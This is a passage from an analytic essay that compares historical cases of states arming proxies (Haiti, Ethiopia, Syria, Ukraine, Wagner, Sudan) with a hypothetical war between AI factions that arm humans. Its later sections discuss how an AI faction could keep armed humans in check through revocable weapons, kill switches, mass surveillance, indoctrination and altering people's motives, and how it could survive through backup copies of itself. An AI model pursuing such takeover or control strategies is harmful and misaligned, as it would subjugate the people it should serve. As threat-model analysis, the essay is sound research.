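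Toussaint joined the French in the spring of 1794 and attacked the Spaniards who had been supplying him, so he turned on his sponsor in the strict sense. Spain left the war in 1795. British troops, who had landed in September 1793 and kept slavery wherever they ruled, stayed until 1798. Toussaint then defeated his remaining rivals, and in 1801 he issued a constitution that made him governor for life.

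Toussaint still called the colony French, but Napoleon broke the arrangement in 1802 by sending an army with secret orders to disarm the black soldiers and deport their officers. The French general, Charles Leclerc, seized Toussaint and shipped him to France, where he died in prison. Some of Toussaint's generals helped Leclerc collect muskets from the population, but they changed sides after word arrived that France was restoring slavery on the island of Guadeloupe. Yellow fever killed Leclerc and most of his army, and when war with Britain resumed in 1803, the British navy cut off reinforcements. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had commanded under Toussaint, declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

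France suffered severe blowback, losing its richest colony and tens of thousands of soldiers. But it had armed these people as free citizens and then tried to take back both their freedom and their weapons. Sponsors also made the first hostile move in most of the attacks that Popovic recorded.

Independence did not give ordinary Haitians everything they had fought for. Toussaint and Dessalines both used soldiers to keep former slaves working on plantations. In 1825 France sent warships and made Haiti agree to pay 150 million francs for recognition. Even so, the Haitians governed themselves, and nobody re-enslaved them.

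### Italy and Menelik

Italy made the mistake of arming a man in Ethiopia who already ruled a state. In the 1880s Italy was expanding inland from the Red Sea coast, and the Ethiopian emperor, Yohannes IV, stood in its way. Menelik, who ruled the kingdom of Shewa further south, owed Yohannes obedience but wanted his throne. In 1887 Italy promised Menelik 5,000 rifles in return for staying neutral if Italy fought Yohannes.

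Yohannes died in March 1889 fighting a Sudanese army, and Menelik became emperor. That May he signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. Italy then gave him a loan and a much larger supply of weapons, usually put at 38,000 rifles and 28 cannon. The Italian text required him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, which would have made Ethiopia a protectorate, but the Amharic text made this optional.

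Italy and Menelik had lost their shared enemy, and they fell out over the treaty the next year. Menelik kept buying guns, and France, which was glad to see Italy fail, let many of them through its port of Djibouti. He renounced the treaty in 1893. Italian troops pushed further into northern Ethiopia in 1895, and on 1 March 1896, at Adwa, about 100,000 Ethiopians destroyed an Italian army of fewer than 20,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

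The importance of the Italian rifles is hard to judge because Menelik had several suppliers and a very large army. Without them, he would probably have bought more from France. Before arming Menelik, Italy should have considered what he would want once Yohannes was gone and who else would sell him weapons.

Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941. Weapons that had been good enough to defend Ethiopia at Adwa were inadequate two generations later, and weapons in human hands might fall behind an AI faction's much sooner.

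### The Brussels Act

While Italy was sending rifles to Menelik, it was also meeting with sixteen other governments in Brussels to discuss how to keep rifles away from Africans. The General Act they signed in July 1890 dealt mostly with the slave trade, but two of its articles, printed in The London Gazette in 1892, closely resemble a pact that AI factions might make to keep humans unarmed.

Article VIII banned the import of firearms, especially rifles, between latitudes 20° north and 22° south, an area that included most of Africa below the Sahara except the far south. The stated reasons were humane. The signatories said that guns fed the slave trade and wars between African peoples, and that the African population could not be preserved without a ban.

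Under the ban, Article IX required importers to leave their guns in a public warehouse. They could remove them only with permission, which officials would normally refuse for rifles and other modern weapons. Individuals could get an exemption if they guaranteed that they would not pass the gun on. Officials would register and mark each such weapon and could revoke the owner's licence. The Act treated old flintlock muskets more leniently. Governments could arm their own forces as they pleased, so the colonial armies kept their rifles.

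These rules drew a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons, and the warehouses made cheating easier to notice. But the signatories had no real penalty for a government that let guns through.

The Act worked better in some places than others. In Ethiopia it failed almost completely, because France gained more from a well-armed Menelik than from Italian success. Smugglers moved guns across the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean, and colonial officials often lacked the staff to stop them. In West Africa, Samori Touré, who was resisting the French, had bought rifles through British Sierra Leone. That supply largely ended in the early 1890s, partly because of the Act and partly because French troops cut his route to the coast. His blacksmiths copied modern rifles by hand but could not make enough, and the French captured him in 1898.

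The ban seems to have worked better where the colonial powers had divided up the land and wanted to keep it, because they shared an interest in keeping rifles out. In the Maji Maji rising of 1905 to 1907, people in German East Africa faced machine guns with spears, arrows and old muskets. The Act does not fully explain this imbalance. Europeans had machine guns, steamships and plenty of money, and would probably have conquered most of the continent anyway.

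In the First World War, both sides in East Africa badly needed men and recruited African soldiers in large numbers. Britain's regiment there, the King's African Rifles, grew to more than 30,000 men. But both sides put these soldiers under European officers and gave them no territory of their own. An AI faction that wanted human soldiers but didn't want to create an independent human power might do the same, arming people only in units that it commanded.

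### Why Saint-Domingue ended differently from Tlaxcala

The strength of the armed people at the moment of victory does not explain why Toussaint's side won its freedom and Tlaxcala did not. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans brought perhaps 60,000 soldiers to a siege alongside about 1,000 Spaniards. Toussaint's army numbered only around 20,000 in 1801, and he faced one of the strongest states in Europe.

What happened after the first victory matters more:

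| Armed people | Who else could supply them afterwards? | Did they hold territory under their own commanders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, after 1521 | Nobody | Yes, but Spaniards were arriving and rival allies surrounded them | Tribute, with privileges and a native council |
| Great Lakes nations, after 1763 | Nobody at first, then Britain against the United States | Yes, until settlers overwhelmed them | Better terms for some decades, then the loss of most of their land |
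| Saint-Domingue, after 1793 | France, Spain or Britain, which were at war | Yes, eventually the whole colony | Independence |
| Ethiopia, after 1889 | France and Russia | Yes, an existing state | Independence until 1936 |

In 1520 the Aztecs sent envoys to the Tlaxcalans to propose an alliance against the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans instead helped the Spaniards destroy Tenochtitlan, and after that no rival power was left to make them another offer. In Saint-Domingue the rivalry between European empires lasted, with one short pause, from the first Spanish offer until independence. Toussaint used it to change sponsors, and the British navy unintentionally helped Dessalines by fighting France. Humans allied to an AI faction might therefore be safer if the war ended in a draw than if their own side won.

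Spain's allies in Mexico also had separate aims. Tlaxcala fought for its own interests and was itself split between Maxixcatl's party and Xicotencatl's. Tetzcoco and Huexotzinco had their own quarrels, so a revolt by one ally would probably have brought the others in on the Spanish side. Hassig thinks Mexico's peoples understood too late that the Spaniards were not just another player in their old rivalries. The people of Saint-Domingue were bitterly divided too, and some free people of colour had owned slaves. But the threat of slavery gave nearly everyone the same reason to fight, and they had learned from events in Guadeloupe what a French victory would mean.

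Disease favoured the Spanish in Mexico but the Haitians in their war against France. Smallpox killed large numbers of Mexicans, including Maxixcatl, while yellow fever ruined Leclerc's army, which France also had to send across an ocean. An AI faction would not catch yellow fever, and it might already have machines among the humans it wanted to disarm, so those humans would probably lack the natural defences the Haitians had.

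Kokotajlo asks why nobody exploited the conquistadors' divisions. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Yet no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and won. He thinks the Spaniards were united in the ways that mattered, and he expects AI systems to conquer the world "just fine even while competing fiercely with each other". The Brussels Act partly supports his view, because governments that distrusted one another still agreed to keep Africans poorly armed. The cases of Saint-Domingue and Ethiopia count against it.

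Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to the Spaniards' experience of such encounters, which the locals lacked, and this may be part of the answer. The Tlaxcalans had known Europeans for less than two years when Tenochtitlan fell. Toussaint had lived under French rule for about 50 years before the revolt, and Menelik had dealt with European envoys and arms dealers for more than a decade. Both understood their sponsors well enough to see what set those sponsors against each other. Humans would need a similar understanding of AI factions. Even with that understanding, the people of Saint-Domingue needed more than 12 years of war to win independence, far longer than humans would have on Alexander's timescale.

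## Could an AI sponsor keep armed humans under control?

A musket works for whoever holds it, so Napoleon's soldiers had to collect the muskets in Saint-Domingue by hand, and the attempt helped provoke the revolt that defeated him. An AI faction could instead give humans weapons that stop working when it sends a signal, or when it stops sending one. Such support is revocable, which means the sponsor can later withdraw it, disable it or stop supplying it. If everything a faction gave to humans were revocable, it would have much less reason to fear them.

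### What a sponsor could take back

Some weapons stay usable much longer than others once their supplier's support ends. A rifle can work for decades, though its ammunition may run out in a week of heavy fighting. A drone may need spare parts, maps, a radio link and software updates. A faction could also make a weapon require a new code every day. The weapon would stop working if no code arrived, so humans could not keep it working just by blocking a shutdown signal.

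But each control also gives a rival something to attack. If a faction can switch off ten thousand drones with one signal, a rival that learned to forge the signal could switch them off during a battle. If the drones need daily codes, a rival could disable them by jamming the transmission of the codes. The faction could issue codes that last for a month, but then humans planning a revolt would have up to a month of working drones.

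Knowledge is much harder to take back, since a faction cannot make engineers forget what it taught them. It could choose to share knowledge that goes out of date, such as a list of flaws in the rival's software, which becomes useless once the rival repairs them or loses the war. General skills, such as building machines or defending a computer network, stay useful against anyone, and people can teach them to others whom the faction has never met.

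Whether a faction could reverse an enhancement depends on how the enhancement works. If people plan better because they consult an AI adviser, the faction can disconnect the adviser, though they will keep whatever they learned from it. If the enhancement depends on a drug, the faction can stop the doses. The faction could not undo a surgical or genetic change without getting hold of each person.

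A faction that gave humans self-rule could take it back only by sending machines to conquer their territory. By then, the humans would have had time to choose leaders, hide supplies and find out whom they could trust. They might also have started making the parts and ammunition that their sponsor meant to ration. Samori Touré's blacksmiths could not copy enough rifles to hold off the French, but humans whom an AI had taught engineering might do better. A faction that wanted to be able to take back its weapons would therefore have to limit how much it taught its human allies and how much self-rule it gave them, which would make them less useful.

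### Missiles on loan in Syria

The United States tried something close to revocable weapons in Syria. In early 2014 it let the CIA give TOWs, American guided anti-tank missiles, to rebel groups the agency had vetted. According to Bellingcat's *Seven Years of War* (2018), the rebels had to film the preparation and launch of each missile before they could get another. Rebels told WGBH (2014) that they also had to hand in the spent canisters and never received more than five missiles at a time. They resented this "lending library" approach.

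The missiles were still useful. Of the TOW launches that Bellingcat analysed, 76% hit their targets, although rebels had more reason to publish hits than misses. The missiles destroyed many government tanks during a rebel offensive in Idlib province in 2015. Then the rebels lost the city of Aleppo, foreign supporters lost interest, and in 2017 the United States ended the programme. Recorded launches of guided anti-tank missiles of all kinds fell from 655 in 2016 to 226 in 2017 and 64 in 2018. Quieter fronts explain some of the fall, and rebels may have filmed less once nobody required footage. But groups that receive five missiles at a time cannot stockpile many, so the United States avoided the problem it had with the Stingers in Afghanistan.

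Ending the supply did not give the United States control over what the rebels did next. In 2018 they used some of their remaining missiles against each other. In 2019 Turkey, which wanted to slow a government advance, began sending them missiles again, and recorded launches rose to 167. A rival AI faction could likewise arm humans whose first sponsor had cut them off.

*Weapons of the Islamic State* (Conflict Armament Research, 2017) analysed more than 40,000 items that local forces had recovered from the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Some were weapons that the United States had bought in Eastern Europe and apparently passed on to Syrian rebels. In the fastest case, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015, and Iraqi police recovered its launch tube from the Islamic State in Ramadi 59 days later. The Islamic State captured some of these weapons in battle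 and obtained others when rebel groups merged. In June 2016 it defeated a force that the United States had trained specifically to fight it, and filmed a captured crate of rockets.

For most of its purchases, the United States promised the selling country in writing not to pass the weapons on without its consent. It broke these promises, so written agreements failed to restrain the sponsor as well as the rebels. The Islamic State also modified weapons it obtained. In Mosul, the investigators found a Romanian rocket that the group's workshops had altered to fit a launcher of their own design. If a sponsor supplies ammunition but withholds the weapon that fires it, a group that holds a city and has workshops can build that weapon itself.

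All the diverted weapons that Conflict Armament Research traced to American purchases were of Soviet-standard calibres, so none was a TOW. This may mean the accounting rules worked, and The Washington Post also reported signs that the canister rule had helped. The comparison is rough, because the United States bought East European rockets by the thousand but handed out TOWs five at a time.

Al-Nusra, then al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, obtained many TOW missiles by capturing them or co-opting the groups that had them, according to an article for the Libertarian Institute, a strong critic of the programme. Accounting rules do little about co-opting. In the Idlib offensive, American-backed groups fought in the same alliance as al-Nusra, so a missile crew could film its launch, return the canister and still be helping al-Nusra take a town.

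American officials mostly refused to send weapons they could not control. They repeatedly turned down requests for anti-aircraft missiles, and Fortune (2016) reported that officials were reluctant to release any without a technical control limiting the missiles' use to the war in Syria. An AI faction might likewise arm humans only with weapons it could count or switch off.

### The pause in aid to Ukraine

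A sponsor can also withhold the information that makes weapons effective. Ukraine is a state defending itself, so it is not a proxy in the way the Syrian rebels were, but it relied heavily on American intelligence. After President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky on 28 February 2025, the United States paused military aid and, by 5 March, intelligence sharing. Ukraine kept its American rocket launchers, but a Ukrainian officer quoted in the Daily Herald said that the coordinates of Russian targets had stopped arriving.

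The pressure worked quickly. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume its help (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley 2025, *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence*). Between the quarrel and the agreement, Russia retook about 110 square miles of its Kursk region, which Ukraine had invaded the year before. George Barros, a military analyst, was fairly confident that the pause had hastened Ukraine's withdrawal, but he thought Ukraine might have lost the ground anyway (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk advance?*).

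A lost battle would matter more to an AI faction than it did to the United States, which was not fighting Russia itself. A faction that punished its human allies during a war would help the rival it had armed them to fight. Its threat to cut them off would therefore be most believable when the war was going well or after it had ended.

Just Security's *What Just Happened* predicted that the pause would also reduce trust in the United States, including among allies who were not involved, and that Ukraine might share less intelligence in return. Ukraine seems to have become less dependent since then. In October 2026 the French foreign minister said that two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence came from Europe, according to h.ua's *Franse minister* (2026). He had an obvious reason to talk up Europe's share, but Bohdanets (2026), in *Can Europe Fill the Gap?*, also finds Ukraine's dependence on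 American intelligence narrower than many people assume. Only the United States can yet provide space-based warning of missile launches. Ukraine was also discussing European replacements for American air defences and for the Starlink satellite network, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026).

That same month the United States threatened to withhold intelligence again unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian oil refineries. Zelensky confirmed the threat but said the United States had not acted on it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* (2026). Ukraine would probably have looked for more suppliers whatever happened in 2025. Still, a sponsor that uses its leverage gives its ally a good reason to depend on it less. Humans armed by an AI faction could do this only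 if they had another source of supplies, such as another faction or their own factories.

### Fighters without a kill switch

The pause revived a rumour that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of such a feature and argued that the United States did not need one. Owners depend on American spare parts and on sealed electronic units they must send away for repair. Before each mission, they also load information about enemy air defences through a network the United States controls. Without this help, they could keep some jets flying for a while by taking parts from others, but the jets would be much easier to shoot down.

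Some buyers have tried to get out of this arrangement. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft, and the United States refused in 2009. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence said that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) pointed out that outsiders cannot check this claim. Israel won the right to install its own software and do its own major maintenance, though it still needs foreign parts. Its exemption is the more useful precedent, because humans whom a faction badly needed might also be able to demand looser controls in return for their help.

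An AI faction could presumably build the kill switch that the F-35 seems to lack. If it relied on withholding parts and updates instead, this would take weeks or months to have much effect. That threat is enough to restrain an ally who wants a working air force for the next thirty years, but humans attacking their sponsor's data centres might need their weapons for only a day.

### Dependent forces that rebelled anyway

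The Wagner Group, a private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, attacked the Russian state even though it depended on that state for money and ammunition. President Putin later said the government had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in one year. The defence ministry also supplied Wagner's shells, and Prigozhin complained in 2023 that the ministry was withholding them. That June the ministry told all private armies to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence.

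On 24 June Wagner seized a major military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Its fighters shot down several Russian aircraft. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the armed forces, not Putin. The column had come within about 200 kilometres of the capital when he accepted a deal and turned it back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

Rationing shells did not prevent the mutiny, because Wagner already had enough supplies to drive most of the way to Moscow. Its dependence on others for supplies may help explain why the mutiny lasted only a day. Wagner had little hope of supplying itself through a long war, and the regular army did not join it.

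Sudan's Rapid Support Forces lasted much longer. They grew out of militias that President Omar al-Bashir's government had armed in Darfur from 2003. He made them an official force in 2013, partly to protect himself from his own army, and reportedly nicknamed their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, "my protector". In April 2019 Dagalo helped the army overthrow Bashir. Four years later his men went to war with the army during a dispute over how soon they should merge with it. The army wanted the merger within two years, and Dagalo wanted to take ten.

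By then the Rapid Support Forces no longer relied on the Sudanese treasury. They had made money from gold mines and from hiring out fighters for the war in Yemen. United Nations experts also found credible reports that the United Arab Emirates was supplying them with weapons, which the Emirates denies. Their other income allowed the Rapid Support Forces to fight for years against the state that had created them.

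Both wars began when the state was trying to bring the force under closer control. Similarly, the breaks in Popovic's cases often followed a hostile move by the sponsor. This is a problem for revocable weapons, because humans who expect the faction to disable their weapons once it wins have a reason to use them against the faction before it wins. The faction could keep the kill switch secret, but its rival would have a strong reason to look for the switch and tell the humans about it.

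### How good would the controls have to be?

Controls can be worth having even if they sometimes fail. In the illustrative model of victory and betrayal, a faction that could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by arming humans should do so if those humans are less than about 28% likely to turn on it. If they would be 50% likely to revolt without controls, the controls would need to prevent at least 44% of revolts.

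Controls also make humans less effective, as the Syrian rebels complained. Suppose rationing, daily codes and jammed signals meant that human help raised the faction's chance of winning to only 55%. The acceptable risk would fall to about 15%, so the controls would have to prevent about 70% of revolts. A faction would therefore want to focus on controls that do not hinder the fighting, such as watching people closely.

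### Cameras, microphones and military dominance

Shulman makes the strongest case that an AI could control humans by watching them. Patel had asked him whether the Taliban and the Vietcong showed that poorly equipped people can defeat a far more advanced army. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position in both wars. He said they failed to suppress the insurgents because ethics, law and concern for their reputation restrained them, and because they could not keep track of individuals.

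An AI would not have to accept those limits. Shulman pointed out that the world already has billions of smartphones, with enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone. Human governments lack the staff to review all the footage and audio, but AI labour could do so cheaply. He mentioned a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people must carry a device that an AI can use to kill them remotely. The AI could find anyone without one by satellite. Shulman thought a rebellion under those conditions "is just not going to work".

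The conclusion seems right if the conditions hold. Shulman assumes that the government has already surrendered and that the AI controls territory and dominates the air. A faction still fighting a serious rival would not have that dominance. The rival would try to blind its satellites, cut its networks and feed it false pictures. It might even take over the devices and use them to kill the faction's own soldiers.

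A rival could also compete for the humans' loyalty. People who carry a device that can kill them at any moment would have a strong reason to side with anyone able to remove it. If the sponsor made its controls harsher, a rival could win these people over by promising less.

A faction weak enough to need humans may also be too weak to control them, but this depends on what it has lost. If it has lost its robots but kept its data centres, it could still read every message and might see a revolt coming. It would have few machines to send against the rebels, so it would have to rely on disabling their weapons. If it has lost its data centres, it might not have the computing power to watch everyone. It could then watch only the leaders, who would be the most useful to watch.

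Surveillance would probably work much better after the war. A faction that had defeated its last serious rival might soon have the dominance that Shulman assumes, and humans would then find it very hard to organise a revolt. This weakens the argument that victory is the most dangerous moment for a sponsor. The danger might peak slightly earlier, when the rival was clearly losing but the sponsor had not yet rebuilt its forces. Humans who understood this would know they had little time to act or secure guarantees.

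### Choosing or raising loyal humans

Choosing recruits carefully might reduce the need to control them. Human sponsors often know little about the rebels they arm. An AI faction might have years of a person's messages and purchases, and it could test people with minor tasks before trusting them with anything dangerous. But people who knew that a faction was reading their messages would be careful about what they wrote. Even sincere loyalty might not last, since the general in McMahon and Slantchev's model attempts a coup once the enemy is weak enough.

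A patient faction could try to raise loyal soldiers from childhood, as some human rulers did. Ottoman officials took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained many of them as janissaries, the sultan's infantry. The janissaries had no ties to powerful local families and were among the best soldiers in Europe. In 1622, after rumours spread that Sultan Osman II planned to replace them with a new army, they overthrew him, and he was then murdered. Egypt's rulers likewise bought slaves and trained them as soldiers, known as mamluks. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan and soon took the throne.

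Even a lifetime of training did not stop soldiers from acquiring interests of their own, above all in keeping their position. An AI might do better, since it could talk to each child every day and adjust what it said. Shulman's doubt that AI propaganda would be a magic weapon applies here too, although he was thinking of persuading adults. Raising a generation would also take about twenty years, which is too long for a losing faction that might have only months.

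A faction with advanced enough technology might alter people's motives directly, perhaps as a condition of enhancing them. If this worked completely, those people would no longer have aims of their own and would be closer to drones than to proxies, so arming them would not return any power to humanity. Anyone offered an enhancement by an AI faction would have good reason to ask what else it would change.

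### Other differences from Cold War sponsors

The human record is a poor guide to AI sponsors in several further ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction:

- Distance. Humans living beside their sponsor could do it more damage than Afghans could do to the United States, but it could also watch them more easily. For a faction too weak to watch them well, living close together makes arming humans more dangerous.

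- Law and public opinion. Without courts or voters to restrain it, a faction could punish disloyalty as harshly as it liked. This makes humans easier to frighten, but it also gives people who expect no mercy after the war more reason to strike first.

- Speed. A faction could detect a plot and disable weapons within seconds. If its technology also advanced quickly, the weapons it gave humans might be no threat to it a year later. Both make arming humans safer.

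- The gap in ability. A much more capable sponsor would be better at predicting humans and at building controls they could not break. But a wide gap also means that humans add less to its chances of winning, so it lowers both the risk and the reward. It offers little protection if the rival is just as capable and breaks the controls on the humans' behalf.

- Whether the sponsor can be destroyed. Shulman suggested that an AI might care little about losing individual copies of itself, because training constantly creates and deletes them. It might be content as long as some copies survived, along with enough equipment at a remote site to rebuild industry. Such a faction could lose every data centre that humans could reach and still recover, so it could afford to take risks with them. Shulman stressed that the equipment would require extremely advanced technology. A faction that ran on a few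 known data centres and had no such backup could be wiped out by the people it had armed.
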